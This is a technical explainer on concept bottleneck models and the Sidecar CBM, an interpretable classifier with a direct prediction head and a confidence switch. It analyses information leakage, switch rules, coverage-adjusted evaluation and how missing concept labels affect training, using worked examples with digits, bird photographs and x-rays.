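# Sidecar concept models: explaining a classifier with a concept model placed beside it

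## Concept bottleneck models and what missing concept labels do to them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts, which are human-named properties of the input, such as "has a pointed bill". Each concept is usually either true or false. The model then predicts the target, such as the species of a bird, from those concepts alone. A user can read the concepts behind the answer "crow" and change one to see whether the answer changes. An ordinary neural network predicts the species directly from pixels, so it has no such concepts to read or change.

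Someone has to label the concepts in a CBM's training examples, and a CBM with too few of these labels loses accuracy, sometimes badly. Sidecar designs try to get around this problem by running a concept model next to a second path that can predict the target without the concepts.

### Two networks in a row

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and a general recipe. Older systems for recognising faces and animals had already predicted named attributes first, but end-to-end neural networks overtook them in accuracy. The recipe turns almost any such network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a loss that trains each neuron to predict its concept.

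A small task makes the parts easy to follow. Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022), in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, the paper that introduced the Sidecar CBM, use it as their illustration: given an image of a handwritten digit, say whether the digit is odd or even. The ten concepts are "is a zero", "is a one" and so on up to nine. The concept labelling model $f$ takes the image $x$ and returns ten scores, one per concept. The target model $g$ takes those ten numbers, never the image, and returns odd or even. The whole prediction is

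$$\hat{y} = g(f(x))$$

and $f(x)$ serves as the explanation: the model saw a three, so it answered "odd". (Koh and colleagues swap the letters and write $f(g(x))$.) The correct concept vector for any digit contains a single one and nine zeros, a detail that matters once $f$ starts making mistakes.

### Three ways to train it

Each training example $i$ consists of an input $x_i$, a vector of concept labels $c_i$ with entries $c_i^j$, and a target label $y_i$. The loss $L_C$ measures how wrong a concept prediction is, and the loss $L_Y$ measures how wrong a target prediction is.

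Independent training fits the two networks separately, so that $g$ only ever sees true concepts:

$$\min_f \sum_i \sum_j L_C\big(f_j(x_i),\, c_i^j\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_g \sum_i L_Y\big(g(c_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Sequential training fits $f$ in the same way, freezes it, and then fits $g$ to whatever $f$ puts out:

$$\min_g \sum_i L_Y\big(g(f(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Joint training fits both at once, with a weight $\lambda$ on the concepts:

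$$\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(g(f(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(f_j(x_i),\, c_i^j\big) \Big]$$

The joint model turns into an ordinary network, whose middle neurons need not mean anything, as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, and approaches the sequential model as $\lambda$ grows.

With complete concept labels, the bottleneck hurts performance a fair amount on some tasks and little on others. Koh and colleagues tried all three regimes on CUB, a standard set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. An ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the test photographs, compared with 19.9% for the joint CBM, 24.0% for the independent one and 24.3% for the sequential one. On knee x-rays, where the target is the severity of arthritis and radiologists supplied ten concepts, all three bottlenecks did about as well as an ordinary network or slightly better.

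### Interventions

Because the target depends on the input only through the concepts, a person can overwrite a predicted concept and let $g$ recompute the answer. Such an intervention can correct a mistake or test whether, for example, the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not found a bone spur. On the x-rays, supplying the true values of just two concepts reduced the average error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

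How well this works depends on the training regime. The independent model had the lowest error when Koh and colleagues corrected all ten concepts, but a slightly higher error than the others when they corrected none. Its target model was trained on true concepts, so corrected concepts matched its training input, while raw predictions did not. A joint model with a very small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when the researchers fed it true concepts, because its neurons no longer represented the concepts they were labelled with.

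Interventions also show whether a network has a real bottleneck. A network can predict the concepts and the target separately from the same image, and may do both very well. But overwriting a concept in such a network doesn't change the predicted target, because the target isn't computed from the concepts.

### Hard values, soft values and leakage

For each concept, $f$ produces a number between 0 and 1. A soft CBM passes that number to $g$ unchanged. A hard CBM first applies a threshold, so $g$ receives only ones and zeros. Soft values usually give better accuracy, but some of that improvement comes from information unrelated to the concepts. Researchers call this leakage.

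The clearest demonstration is in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a soft sequential CBM on the odd-or-even task with only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the training and test images. The true value of both concepts was then "no" for every image, which gave no information about parity, so the model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. Later papers describe the experiment with threes and fours instead.

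The extra accuracy comes from the exact values of the scores. Suppose $f$ scores one image at 0.04 for "is a four" and another at 0.001. Both scores mean "no", but the first image lies closer to $f$'s boundary for fours, so the score carries some information about the image's shape. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "four" score closely followed the main direction in which the images vary, and that this one direction was enough to predict parity with 86% accuracy. The scores therefore gave $g$ rough information about the image itself.

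Thresholding turns soft concept values into hard ones by removing the decimals. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) ran a version of the test with threes and fours. With those digits missing from the data, soft values gave 67.3% accuracy and hard values gave 50.5%, about chance. With all ten digits present, hard values gave 59.6%. This is close to the 60% expected from a model that uses only the two concepts, which would be right on two digits in ten and right half the time on the other eight.

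Leakage makes both the explanation and the interventions unreliable. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs both have. A jointly trained soft model can still tell the two animals apart if $f$ learns to score fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs. A person reading the scores sees that both concepts are present in either case, but cannot tell that the small gap between the two scores determines the prediction. If that person sets "fur" to 1, the correction erases the information in the gap, and the prediction may get worse.

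Hard values are the usual remedy for leakage, and Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues say that thresholding prevents it completely. That seems fair for the digit task but is too strong as a general claim. Mahinpei and colleagues also built meaningless concepts by cutting the space of images with random planes and recording which side each image fell on. The hard values of one such concept predicted parity with 56% accuracy, and those of a hundred reached 78%. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out a similar problem with the bird benchmark in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The standard version of CUB sets each concept by majority vote within a species, so every photograph of that species carries the same vector, which effectively identifies the species. A model that recognises the species by any cue can therefore reproduce all 112 concept values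 it learned for that species, including leg colour when the legs are out of the frame.

### How a bad concept prediction spreads

In the digit task with independent training and hard values, $g$ was trained on exactly ten different inputs, each with a single 1 and nine 0s, and learnt the right answer for all ten. If $f$ then receives a badly written seven, it might give 0.4 to "is a seven", 0.35 to "is a one" and almost nothing to the rest. No score reaches a threshold of 0.5, so $g$ receives ten 0s.

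Training did not determine what the target model should output for ten zeros, so its answer depends on where its weights happened to settle, and it gives that same answer every time. If the answer is "even", the model labels every image that produces ten zeros as even and is right on about half of them. With 200 bird species instead of two parities, a constant answer would be right on about one photograph in 200.

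Other concept errors do less damage or are harder to notice. If $f$ mistakes the seven for a one, $g$ receives a familiar vector and correctly predicts "odd", but the explanation is wrong. If $f$ mistakes it for a four, $g$ wrongly predicts "even", and nothing about the vector looks unusual. In the Sidecar paper, Lockhart and colleagues single out the unfamiliar vector. They train their target model only on correct concepts, so a wrong prediction from $f$ can be unlike anything in the target model's training data and cause that model to fail too.

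Sequential training reduces this problem because $g$ is trained on the outputs of $f$, including its mistakes, and can learn the most likely class for a vector of ten zeros. That prediction is still a guess, because the vector no longer contains any information that distinguishes a smudged seven from a smudged eight.

### Two ways to be short of concept labels

"Too few concept labels" can mean that people labelled few of the examples or few of the concepts.

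*Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where every training image has a target label but only a small subset also has concept vectors. This harms $f$, which must learn to recognise concepts from that subset. The target model $g$ may be barely affected. In the digit task, for example, it needs only one labelled example of each digit. The loss of accuracy starts with $f$'s concept predictions and spreads in the way described above.

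Every example has a target label, so a network that predicts odd or even straight from the image can learn from all of them. An independently trained $f$ can learn only from the examples that also have concept labels, which leaves most of the target labels unused.

The effect of missing labels also depends on how the training code handles them. If the code skips them, $f$ has less to learn from, but if it fills them with zeros, $f$ learns something false. Suppose three quarters of the sevens are labeled with ten zeros because their labels are missing. The best-calibrated score for "is a seven" is then 0.25, even for a perfectly clear seven. This is below the threshold, so $g$ again receives ten zeros.

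When the concept list is too short, $g$ can't predict the target reliably even if $f$ is perfect, because the concepts don't contain enough information to determine it. Mahinpei and colleagues show this with a toy problem that has three independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time, and a target that is true when at least two of them are. A model that knows only two of the concepts can be certain of the target when they agree, which happens half the time. When they disagree, it has to guess and is right half the time, so its best possible accuracy is 75%, which is what their network scored. (They put the maximum at about 83%, which looks like an arithmetic error.) A soft, jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts scored above 90%, because the third concept had leaked into the scores for the first two.

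The same thing happens with real photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga trained CBMs on the birds with only 22 concepts (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026). An independent CBM identified 47.6% of the species correctly, while a hybrid model, which adds 500 unlabelled neurons next to the concepts, reached 73.3%. The two predicted the concepts themselves almost equally well, so the independent CBM's lower species accuracy cannot be due to its $f$. In an earlier experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues removed concepts from the training data (*Concept Embedding Models*, 2022). Plain CBMs lost much more accuracy than hybrids and models with richer concept representations, which lost only a little.

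Even the bird benchmark's full set of concepts may be incomplete. Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the true concepts as annotated on each photograph, and the best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time. The reported accuracy of published CBMs is more than 70%. Only one crowd worker annotated each photograph and the annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, but the gap is too wide to assume that the concepts alone produce the published results.

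Espinosa Zarlenga concludes from such results that some leakage is desirable. He argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a useful model needs a way to let the missing information through, provided that interventions still work. One objection is that the listed concepts then no longer account for the answer. He replies that with an incomplete list, even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions. This reply is only half convincing, because the concepts in a strict hard bottleneck do account for the answer it gives, although that answer is often wrong when there are too few concepts.

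The two shortages also have to be detected differently. When $f$ has been trained on too few examples, its scores are often middling, and a confidence check can catch many of the bad predictions before they reach $g$. When the concept list is too short, $f$ can be confident and correct about every concept on it while $g$ still lacks information it needs, and the same check won't detect the problem. Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso designed the Sidecar CBM for data in which only some examples have concept labels, and a confidence check determines whether it uses its concepts at all.

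## The Sidecar concept bottleneck model: two predictions and a switch

Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, of J.P. Morgan AI Research, published the Sidecar CBM in November 2022. It makes two predictions of the target for every input, one from the concepts, as in any CBM, and one directly from the input. A switch chooses between them. When the predicted concepts look certain enough, the user gets the concepts and the prediction made from them. Otherwise the user gets the direct prediction without an explanation.

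### Two outputs from one network

An ordinary concept labelling model $f$ returns only concept scores. In the Sidecar CBM it returns the concept predictions $c$ and also a target prediction $t$, which comes from an extra output, the direct head. In the digit task, $f$ would return its ten concept scores plus one score for "odd" and one for "even". The target model $g$ stays as it was and returns its own scores for odd and even. The final prediction is

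$$y = a \cdot g(c) + (1-a)\cdot t$$

where $a$, the output of the abstention switch, is either 1 or 0. If $a = 1$, the second term disappears and the answer is $g(c)$. If $a = 0$, the first term disappears and the answer is $t$.

The formula printed in the paper instead uses $a$ and $1-a$ as exponents, $g(c)^a + t^{\,1-a}$. Since any positive number to the power 0 is 1, this adds 1 to whichever output the switch chose. Scores of 0.98 for odd and 0.02 for even would become 1.98 and 1.02. The predicted class stays the same, but the scores are no longer probabilities. Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso almost certainly meant to multiply by $a$ and $1-a$.

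A standard CBM cannot bypass its concept layer, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models. The direct head breaks this defining rule, but on any one input the Sidecar CBM bypasses the concepts either completely or not at all. That makes its answers easier to interpret than those of a model with a side channel, which mixes concepts and other information in the same prediction.

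### The direct head is not a separate black box

The Sidecar CBM produces its concepts and its direct prediction from the same network, although its name suggests a separate attachment. Training either output therefore changes weights that the other relies on. This could help both, since examples without concept labels still have target labels that can help train the shared layers, but it could also hurt one or the other. Whether it helps or hurts, a bank that wanted to add concept explanations to an approved fraud classifier this way would have to replace it with a newly trained one.

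A design for self-driving cars is closer to a literal sidecar. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes, as an alternative to its main design, a concept classifier that runs in parallel with a black-box planner without changing how it drives. The classifier takes the planner's internal representation of the scene and the planned path as input, and a display shows the resulting concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicles", while the car drives. The paper acknowledges that the explanation may be less faithful to how the planner reached its decision, because the planner does not use these concepts to choose a path.

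The Sidecar CBM avoids this drawback by showing concepts only when $g$ has used them. When the direct head gives the answer, $f$ has still computed ten concept scores. A developer could display them, but they would not be the reason for the answer.

"Sidecar CBM" refers only to this architecture. "Sidecar design" has a wider meaning here than in the paper and covers any concept model that runs beside a path that can predict the target without the concepts, whether or not the two share a network.

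### How the switch decides

The switch needs a single number for how uncertain $f$ is about all the concepts together. The textbook choice is their joint entropy. With $m$ concepts, it is

$$H(c \mid x) = -\sum_{c \in \{0,1\}^m} p(c \mid x)\,\log_2 p(c \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every combination of true and false. The entropy is 0 bits when one combination is certain and $m$ bits when all are equally likely. Ten concepts have only 1,024 combinations, but the 112 concepts of the bird benchmark CUB have about $5 \times 10^{33}$, which is too many to sum over. Also, $f$ returns one probability per concept, and those 112 numbers do not determine how likely each combination is.

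Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso use a much cheaper rule. The switch looks only at the largest concept probability:

$$a = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_j c_j > 0.75 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first of two example digit images is a clear three. Suppose $f$ gives 0.96 to "is a three", 0.03 to "is an eight" and almost nothing to the rest, while the direct head gives 0.90 to odd. The largest concept probability is above 0.75, so $a = 1$. With hard values, $g$ receives a 1 for "is a three" and nine 0s, which is one of the ten vectors it was trained on, and it returns perhaps 0.99 for odd. The system outputs odd, with "is a three" as the explanation, and discards the direct head's 0.90.

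The second image is the badly written seven again, with 0.40 for "is a seven" and 0.35 for "is a one". The largest probability is 0.40, so $a = 0$. An ordinary hard CBM would pass ten 0s to $g$, but in the Sidecar CBM the direct head makes the prediction. It might well give "odd" a probability of 0.85, because sevens and ones are both odd and the network doesn't need to distinguish them. The user sees the prediction "odd" but no concept.

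Because 0.75 is higher than the usual threshold of 0.5 for a hard value, $g$ can never receive ten 0s while the switch is open ($a = 1$). So for digits the rule removes the most harmful kind of input, but it does not remove confident mistakes. If $f$ gives the bad seven a score of 0.80 for "is a four", the switch opens, $g$ predicts "even", and the user sees a wrong answer with a wrong reason, even if the direct head was correct.

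A score of 0.75 can also be read as a probability only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that concepts with that score are true about three quarters of the time. Missing labels can ruin the calibration if the training code fills them in with zeros, because $f$ then learns scores that are too low. If three quarters of the sevens have their labels filled in this way, the switch stays closed for every seven, however well the network can recognise them.

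### One confident concept is enough

The rule suits digits because exactly one concept is true of each image. It is much less suitable for tasks where several concepts can be true at once. This is an inference from the rule, not a result that Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso report.

Take a photograph of a bird and a list of four concepts:

| Concept | Score from $f$ | Hard value | Chance that the hard value is right |
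|---|---|---|---|
| black wings | 0.97 | 1 | 97% |
| pointed bill | 0.55 | 1 | 55% |
| striped back | 0.48 | 0 | 52% |
| red crown | 0.52 | 1 | 52% |

The largest score is 0.97, so the switch opens. But $f$'s predictions for the other three concepts are barely better than chance. If the scores are calibrated and the errors are independent, the chance that all four hard values are right is $0.97 \times 0.55 \times 0.52 \times 0.52$, or about 14%. The user sees four definite statements about the bird, at least one of which is probably false, and $g$ predicts the species from all four. Joint entropy would have revealed this uncertainty. Assuming independence again, it is about 3.2 bits out of a possible 4.

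The problem gets worse as the list of concepts gets longer, because every added concept is another chance for a score to exceed 0.75. Suppose each of 112 concepts had only a 5% chance of exceeding 0.75 on a given photograph, independently of the others. The switch would open for $1 - 0.95^{112}$, or 99.7%, of photographs. Real concept scores depend on each other, so that figure is only an illustration, but with a long list the switch may open for nearly every photograph and give little indication of whether to trust the concepts.

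The rule can also fail in the opposite direction, by withholding an explanation when the concept predictions are correct. A chest x-ray of a healthy patient might show none of the listed findings, and $f$ might correctly give each a score of 0.01. These scores mean that every finding is almost certainly absent. But with a largest score of only 0.01, the switch stays closed and the patient gets no explanation. This cannot happen with digits, since every image shows one.

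Some experimental evidence from a different task counts against relying on the largest output. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, tested how well networks that assign several labels to an image can reject images that show none of the known labels. They compared several scores, including the largest raw output, which ranks images in the same order as the largest concept probability would. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary images from a standard photo collection, this score also let in 43.5% of the unfamiliar ones. A score that combined evidence from all the labels let in 33.5%, but adding up the raw outputs let in 95.5%, so it matters a great deal how one combines them. Their better score would not fix the x-ray example either, because it rises with evidence that labels are present but not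 with confidence that they are absent.

### Better switches

One remedy is to judge each concept separately. Nguyen and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Reliable Multilabel Classification*, measure the uncertainty about a label with probability $p$ as $2\min(p, 1-p)$. This is largest at $p = 0.5$ and small at both ends, so a confident "no" counts for as much as a confident "yes". They also show that if the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and $k$ for a missing one, the best policy is to predict the label when $\min(p, 1-p) \le k$ and leave it out otherwise. With $k = 0.25$, this is a two-sided version of the Sidecar threshold that keeps scores of at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. It keeps "black wings" for the bird and drops the other three concepts, while for the healthy patient it keeps every finding and predicts that it is absent.

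It is harder to decide what $g$ should do when a concept's value is missing from its input. The switch could open only if every concept passes, but with a long list it would rarely open. If each of 112 concepts passed 95% of the time, independently, only 0.3% of photographs would get an explanation. The alternative is to train $g$ to accept "unknown" as a third value, alongside true and false.

*ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system along these lines. The system selects one concept at a time, the concept predictor can output "present" or "absent" or abstain, and the diagnostic model learns from incomplete sets of these outputs. The paper also reports the share of correct diagnoses that rested on at least one wrongly predicted concept, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Averaged over five medical imaging datasets, this share was 27.1% for the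 strongest earlier method and 9.6% for ReCAP. The improvement can't be attributed to abstention alone, because ReCAP also chooses its concepts differently and removes those that don't affect the diagnosis. In fact, two earlier methods that took uncertainty into account were less reliable on average than one that ignored it.

Another remedy is to replace the scores with uncertainty estimates from Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout randomly turns off some of a network's neurons during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. The network processes the same image many times, each time with different neurons off, and disagreement between the runs indicates uncertainty. Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso mention this as an option for the Sidecar CBM but do not test it as a switch.

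The earlier leakage paper by Lockhart and colleagues shows what dropout can contribute. They applied a threshold to the concept in each run and averaged the resulting ones and zeros, so a concept that came out true in 60 of 100 runs got a value of 0.6. On an artificial dataset in which one class consisted entirely of points with ambiguous concepts, accuracy was 51.9% with ordinary hard values and 95.2% with the averaged ones. On the odd-or-even task with all ten digits, averaging made no real difference (59.6% and 59.8%). They had to apply the threshold before averaging, because averaging the soft scores let leaked information back in. Accuracy on the version without threes and fours then rose to 64.9%, when it should have been 50%.

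Dropout is a fairly weak detector of errors, though. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, measured the correlation between a model's uncertainty and its wrong predictions on four text datasets, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. Adding dropout to a CBM, with 50 runs per text, raised the correlation from 0.121 to 0.168 on restaurant reviews and from 0.038 to 0.044 on emotions. Using five models instead of one did slightly better on all four datasets. The study measured errors in the final label rather than in the concepts, so a switch designed to detect bad concepts might do better or worse.

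Dropout changes how $f$ estimates the uncertainty about each concept, but the switch still has to combine those estimates. If it still used only the largest one, the bird problem would remain even if every estimate were perfect.

Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, combine them by asking how much the uncertainty matters for the target. They run the target model on every combination of concepts and weight each answer by how likely that combination is:

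$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \in \{0,1\}^m} p(y \mid c) \prod_{k=1}^{m} p_k^{\,c_k} (1-p_k)^{1-c_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of concept $k$. If black wings alone determine the species, uncertainty about the bill, back and crown hardly changes the result. If the species depends on the crown, the probability falls towards the middle and the system declines to answer. The calculation has $2^m$ terms, as joint entropy does, so Joren and colleagues suggest sampling the combinations when there are many concepts. At a 95% confidence threshold, this method raised the share of warbler photographs that the system answered from 17.3% to 74.0%, but lowered the share for flycatchers from 26.9% to 0%. When people also confirmed a random selection of concepts, under a budget of 20%, the system answered 63.5% of the photographs with this method and 46.2% without it.

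The formula assumes that the concepts are independent given the image, which is badly wrong for digits. For the smudged seven, with probabilities of 0.40 for seven and 0.35 for one, it assigns 39% probability to neither digit being present and 14% to both. More than half the weight therefore goes to vectors outside $g$'s training data.

Using this probability as the Sidecar switch would also change the purpose of the switch. A system could predict with high confidence that a digit is odd without being able to tell a one from a seven. Its answer would be safe to use, but "is a seven" would still be a poor explanation. To show concepts only when they are right, the switch has to check the concepts as well as the target.

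### What users keep and lose

On inputs with an explanation, users keep everything an ordinary CBM offers. The answer comes from $g$ with no influence from the direct head, so users can read the concepts, change "is a three" to "is an eight" and watch "odd" become "even".

On the other inputs, users have an ordinary neural network. They have no concepts to read, and changing a hidden concept would not affect $t$. A person could still look at the smudged seven and enter the concept by hand. If the rule is applied literally, that concept's value of 1 would open the switch, and $g$ would predict from the person's label. This works for digits, but for the bird, a person who entered only "black wings" would open the switch while three concept values were still guesses.

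Asking people to confirm concepts can be worthwhile if the system chooses the right ones. Joren and colleagues select the concept whose confirmation is likely to change the prediction most. On photographs of skin lesions, with a required confidence of 95%, their system answered 4.3% of cases without help and 52.9% when experts confirmed concepts under a budget of 20%. The same selection could let the Sidecar CBM explain more of its predictions, but someone would have to spend time confirming concepts.

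The inputs without an explanation are also those where the output of $f$ is uncertain, such as smudged digits and unusual birds, and these are where a user may have the most reason to ask for the reason behind the system's answer. The size of this group depends on the data, the number of concept labels and the threshold. The overall accuracy of the Sidecar CBM depends on how well the direct head handles these inputs.

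## What the Sidecar experiment showed

Lockhart and colleagues tested the Sidecar CBM by deleting a growing share of the concept labels from its training data. When they deleted three quarters of the labels from a set of animal and vehicle photographs, an ordinary CBM gave the right answer about half the time and the Sidecar CBM more than 95% of the time. But the Sidecar CBM explained only one photograph in 200, so almost all of that accuracy came from its direct head.

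### Classes turned into concepts

Lockhart and colleagues made three datasets from the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothes, shoes and bags) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They used each collection's ten classes as concepts and gave every image a broader target. In LivingCIFAR10, their version of CIFAR-10, the concepts include "is a cat" and "is a truck", and the target is whether the photograph shows something living.

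Nobody had to label concepts by hand, because the collections came with class labels. The researchers also knew the true concept of every test image, so they could check the explanations of a model trained on only a quarter of the labels.

The network $f$ was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network pretrained on other photographs, which the researchers fine-tuned on each dataset. They removed concept labels at random with probability 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and ran every condition three times. For comparison, they trained a standard CBM and a classifier that predicts the target directly.

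They report target accuracy, coverage and concept F1. Coverage is the share of images for which the switch opens, which here requires a concept score above 0.75. Concept F1 measures how good the concept predictions are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of concepts that the model correctly marks as present, $FP$ the number it wrongly marks as present, and $FN$ the number it misses. Plain accuracy would be misleading because nine of the ten concepts are false for every image. A model that marks everything as absent gets 90% of the concept values right but has an F1 of 0. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about digits, where a concept accuracy of around 80% is no better than random guessing.

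The most striking result comes from LivingCIFAR10 with 75% of the concept labels removed:

| Model | Target accuracy | Photographs with a concept explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 50.4% | 100% |
| Sidecar CBM | 95.5% | 0.5% |
| Direct classifier | 95.4% | 0% |

The standard CBM averaged 50.4% over three runs, which is worse than always answering "living". Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so that answer would be right 60% of the time, and always answering "not living" would be right 40% of the time. The average is roughly what one would expect if the model gave nearly the same answer to every photograph within a run, but that answer differed between runs.

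### Why the accuracy holds up

The Sidecar CBM's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its two paths. Let $\phi$ be the coverage. The target model $g$ answers for a share $\phi$ of the images, where the switch is open, and the direct head answers for the rest:

$$A_{\text{Sidecar}} = \phi\, A_g^{\text{open}} + (1-\phi)\, A_t^{\text{closed}}$$

Here $A_g^{\text{open}}$ is the accuracy of $g$ on the images where the switch is open, and $A_t^{\text{closed}}$ is the accuracy of the direct head on the others. If the direct head had answered for every image, the accuracy would have been

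$$A_{\text{head}} = \phi\, A_t^{\text{open}} + (1-\phi)\, A_t^{\text{closed}}$$

The last term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other:

$$A_{\text{Sidecar}} - A_{\text{head}} = \phi\,\big(A_g^{\text{open}} - A_t^{\text{open}}\big)$$

The term in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the Sidecar CBM's accuracy differs from its own direct head's accuracy by at most the coverage.

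With a coverage of 0.5%, the concepts could change the Sidecar CBM's accuracy by at most half a percentage point. On the standard CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 photographs, the switch would open for about 50. The 95.5% accuracy is good evidence about the direct head but almost none about the concept model, since a network with a useless concept model and a switch that never opened could have scored the same.

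The direct classifier in the table is a separate network, so the bound does not apply to it. But comparing it with the Sidecar CBM helps show whether training the shared network to predict concepts makes it worse at predicting the target. The Sidecar CBM scored 95.5%, so its direct head must have scored between 95.0% and 96.0%. The separate classifier scored 95.4%, so putting both outputs on one network made little difference to the accuracy of the direct prediction on this dataset.

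The results at moderate coverage are more informative about the design. With half the concept labels removed, $g$ answered for between 42% and 45% of the images on two of the datasets. It could have lowered accuracy substantially if it had often been wrong where the direct head was right. But its task was easy. Once $f$ has confidently recognised a truck, $g$ only has to classify trucks as not alive. If $g$ were right on 99% of the open images and the direct head on 98%, the Sidecar CBM would be about 0.4 points more accurate than the direct head.

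### Why the explanations seem to improve

The Sidecar CBM's concept F1 rises as concept labels are removed, because the score counts only the images for which the switch opens. With fewer labels, the switch opens for fewer images, those on which $f$ is most confident. Losing labels does not make $f$ better at recognising trucks. The standard CBM predicts concepts for every image, including the difficult ones, so the two F1 scores are measured on different sets of images.

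Researchers know this effect well from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. Rejecting more examples reduces the error on the accepted ones but also reduces coverage, the share of inputs accepted (*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, 2024). *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) derives the largest possible improvement. Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of all inputs. A perfect selection rule accepts all the correct predictions first, so the accuracy on accepted inputs is 100% while coverage $\phi$ is at most $a$. Beyond that point it is $a/\phi$, because every further prediction accepted is wrong.

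A model can therefore get worse while its score on accepted inputs improves. For example, when trained on all the labels, $f$ might identify the right concept in 80 of 100 images. If the switch opens for all 100, 80% of the explanations are right. When trained on fewer labels, $f$ might be right on only 60 images, with the switch opening for 45 of those and no others. The explanations are then right 100% of the time, but users get 45 correct explanations instead of 80.

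A better basis for comparison would be the number of correct explanations per 100 images, which is coverage multiplied by the accuracy of the explanations. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes an existing measure, AUGRC, that multiplies accuracy by coverage to reduce the bias towards low coverage. For LivingCIFAR10 with 75% of the labels removed, the Sidecar CBM can give at most 0.5 correct explanations per 100 images, regardless of its F1. For the two datasets with coverage between 42% and 45%, the maximum is 42 to 45.

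The F1 at 0.5% coverage is also unreliable because it is calculated from about 50 photographs per run. That is five per concept on average, and some concepts may not occur at all. Lockhart and colleagues do not say whether they pooled all the concepts into one calculation, which would give a fairly stable score, or calculated F1 separately for each concept and averaged the ten results. The average would be unstable because it would depend on how the software handles a concept that never occurs.

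The error rate on accepted inputs is still useful to someone reading an explanation. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes it as the risk of a "silent" failure, such as the risk to a patient whose diagnosis the system has accepted. Someone who sees "is a cat" wants to know how often such statements are wrong, and F1 on the open images gives at least a rough idea. But the score can't show that the Sidecar CBM has a better concept model than the standard one. To test that, Lockhart and colleagues could have let each model explain only the images it was most confident about, using the same number of images for both.

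### What happened to the deleted labels?

The comparison with the standard CBM has a more serious problem, which is that a shortage of labels is a poor explanation for either the standard CBM's 50.4% accuracy or the Sidecar CBM's 0.5% coverage. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, 5,000 per class, so removing three quarters of the labels should leave about 1,250 positive examples of each concept. A network already trained on other photographs should be able to recognise trucks after seeing 1,250 labelled ones, and it should certainly be confident about more than one photograph in 200.

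The treatment of the deleted labels during training is a more likely cause, but Lockhart and colleagues do not say how those labels entered the loss, so any explanation has to be inferred from the results.

*Multi-label Classification with Partial Annotations using Class-aware Selective Loss* (2021) calls the two common treatments of missing labels "Ignore" (leaving them out of the loss) and "Negative" (counting them as false). It argues that both rest on doubtful assumptions and proposes ignoring only the missing labels that are likely to be true. Counting missing labels as false makes some sense when annotators have recorded only what is present because, as *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) explains, a model trained only on positive labels could predict that everything is present. The Sidecar datasets don't have this problem, because their remaining labels should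 include plenty of negatives.

Suppose that the deleted labels did count as false, as in the example of the sevens. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the formula for what a classifier then learns. If a share $m$ of the true labels is missing at random, then

$$p(\text{label recorded as true} \mid x) = (1-m)\; p(\text{concept is true} \mid x)$$

A well-calibrated $f$ learns the left-hand side. For an unmistakable truck, the probability on the right-hand side is 1, so the score for "is a truck" should be $1-m$.

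Another possibility is that the training code replaced each deleted label with 0.5, halfway between true and false. The score for an unmistakable truck would then be $(1-m) + 0.5m$, or $1 - m/2$. The two treatments lead to quite different scores:

| Labels removed | Top score if deleted labels count as false | Top score if deleted labels become 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.875 |
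| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.625 |

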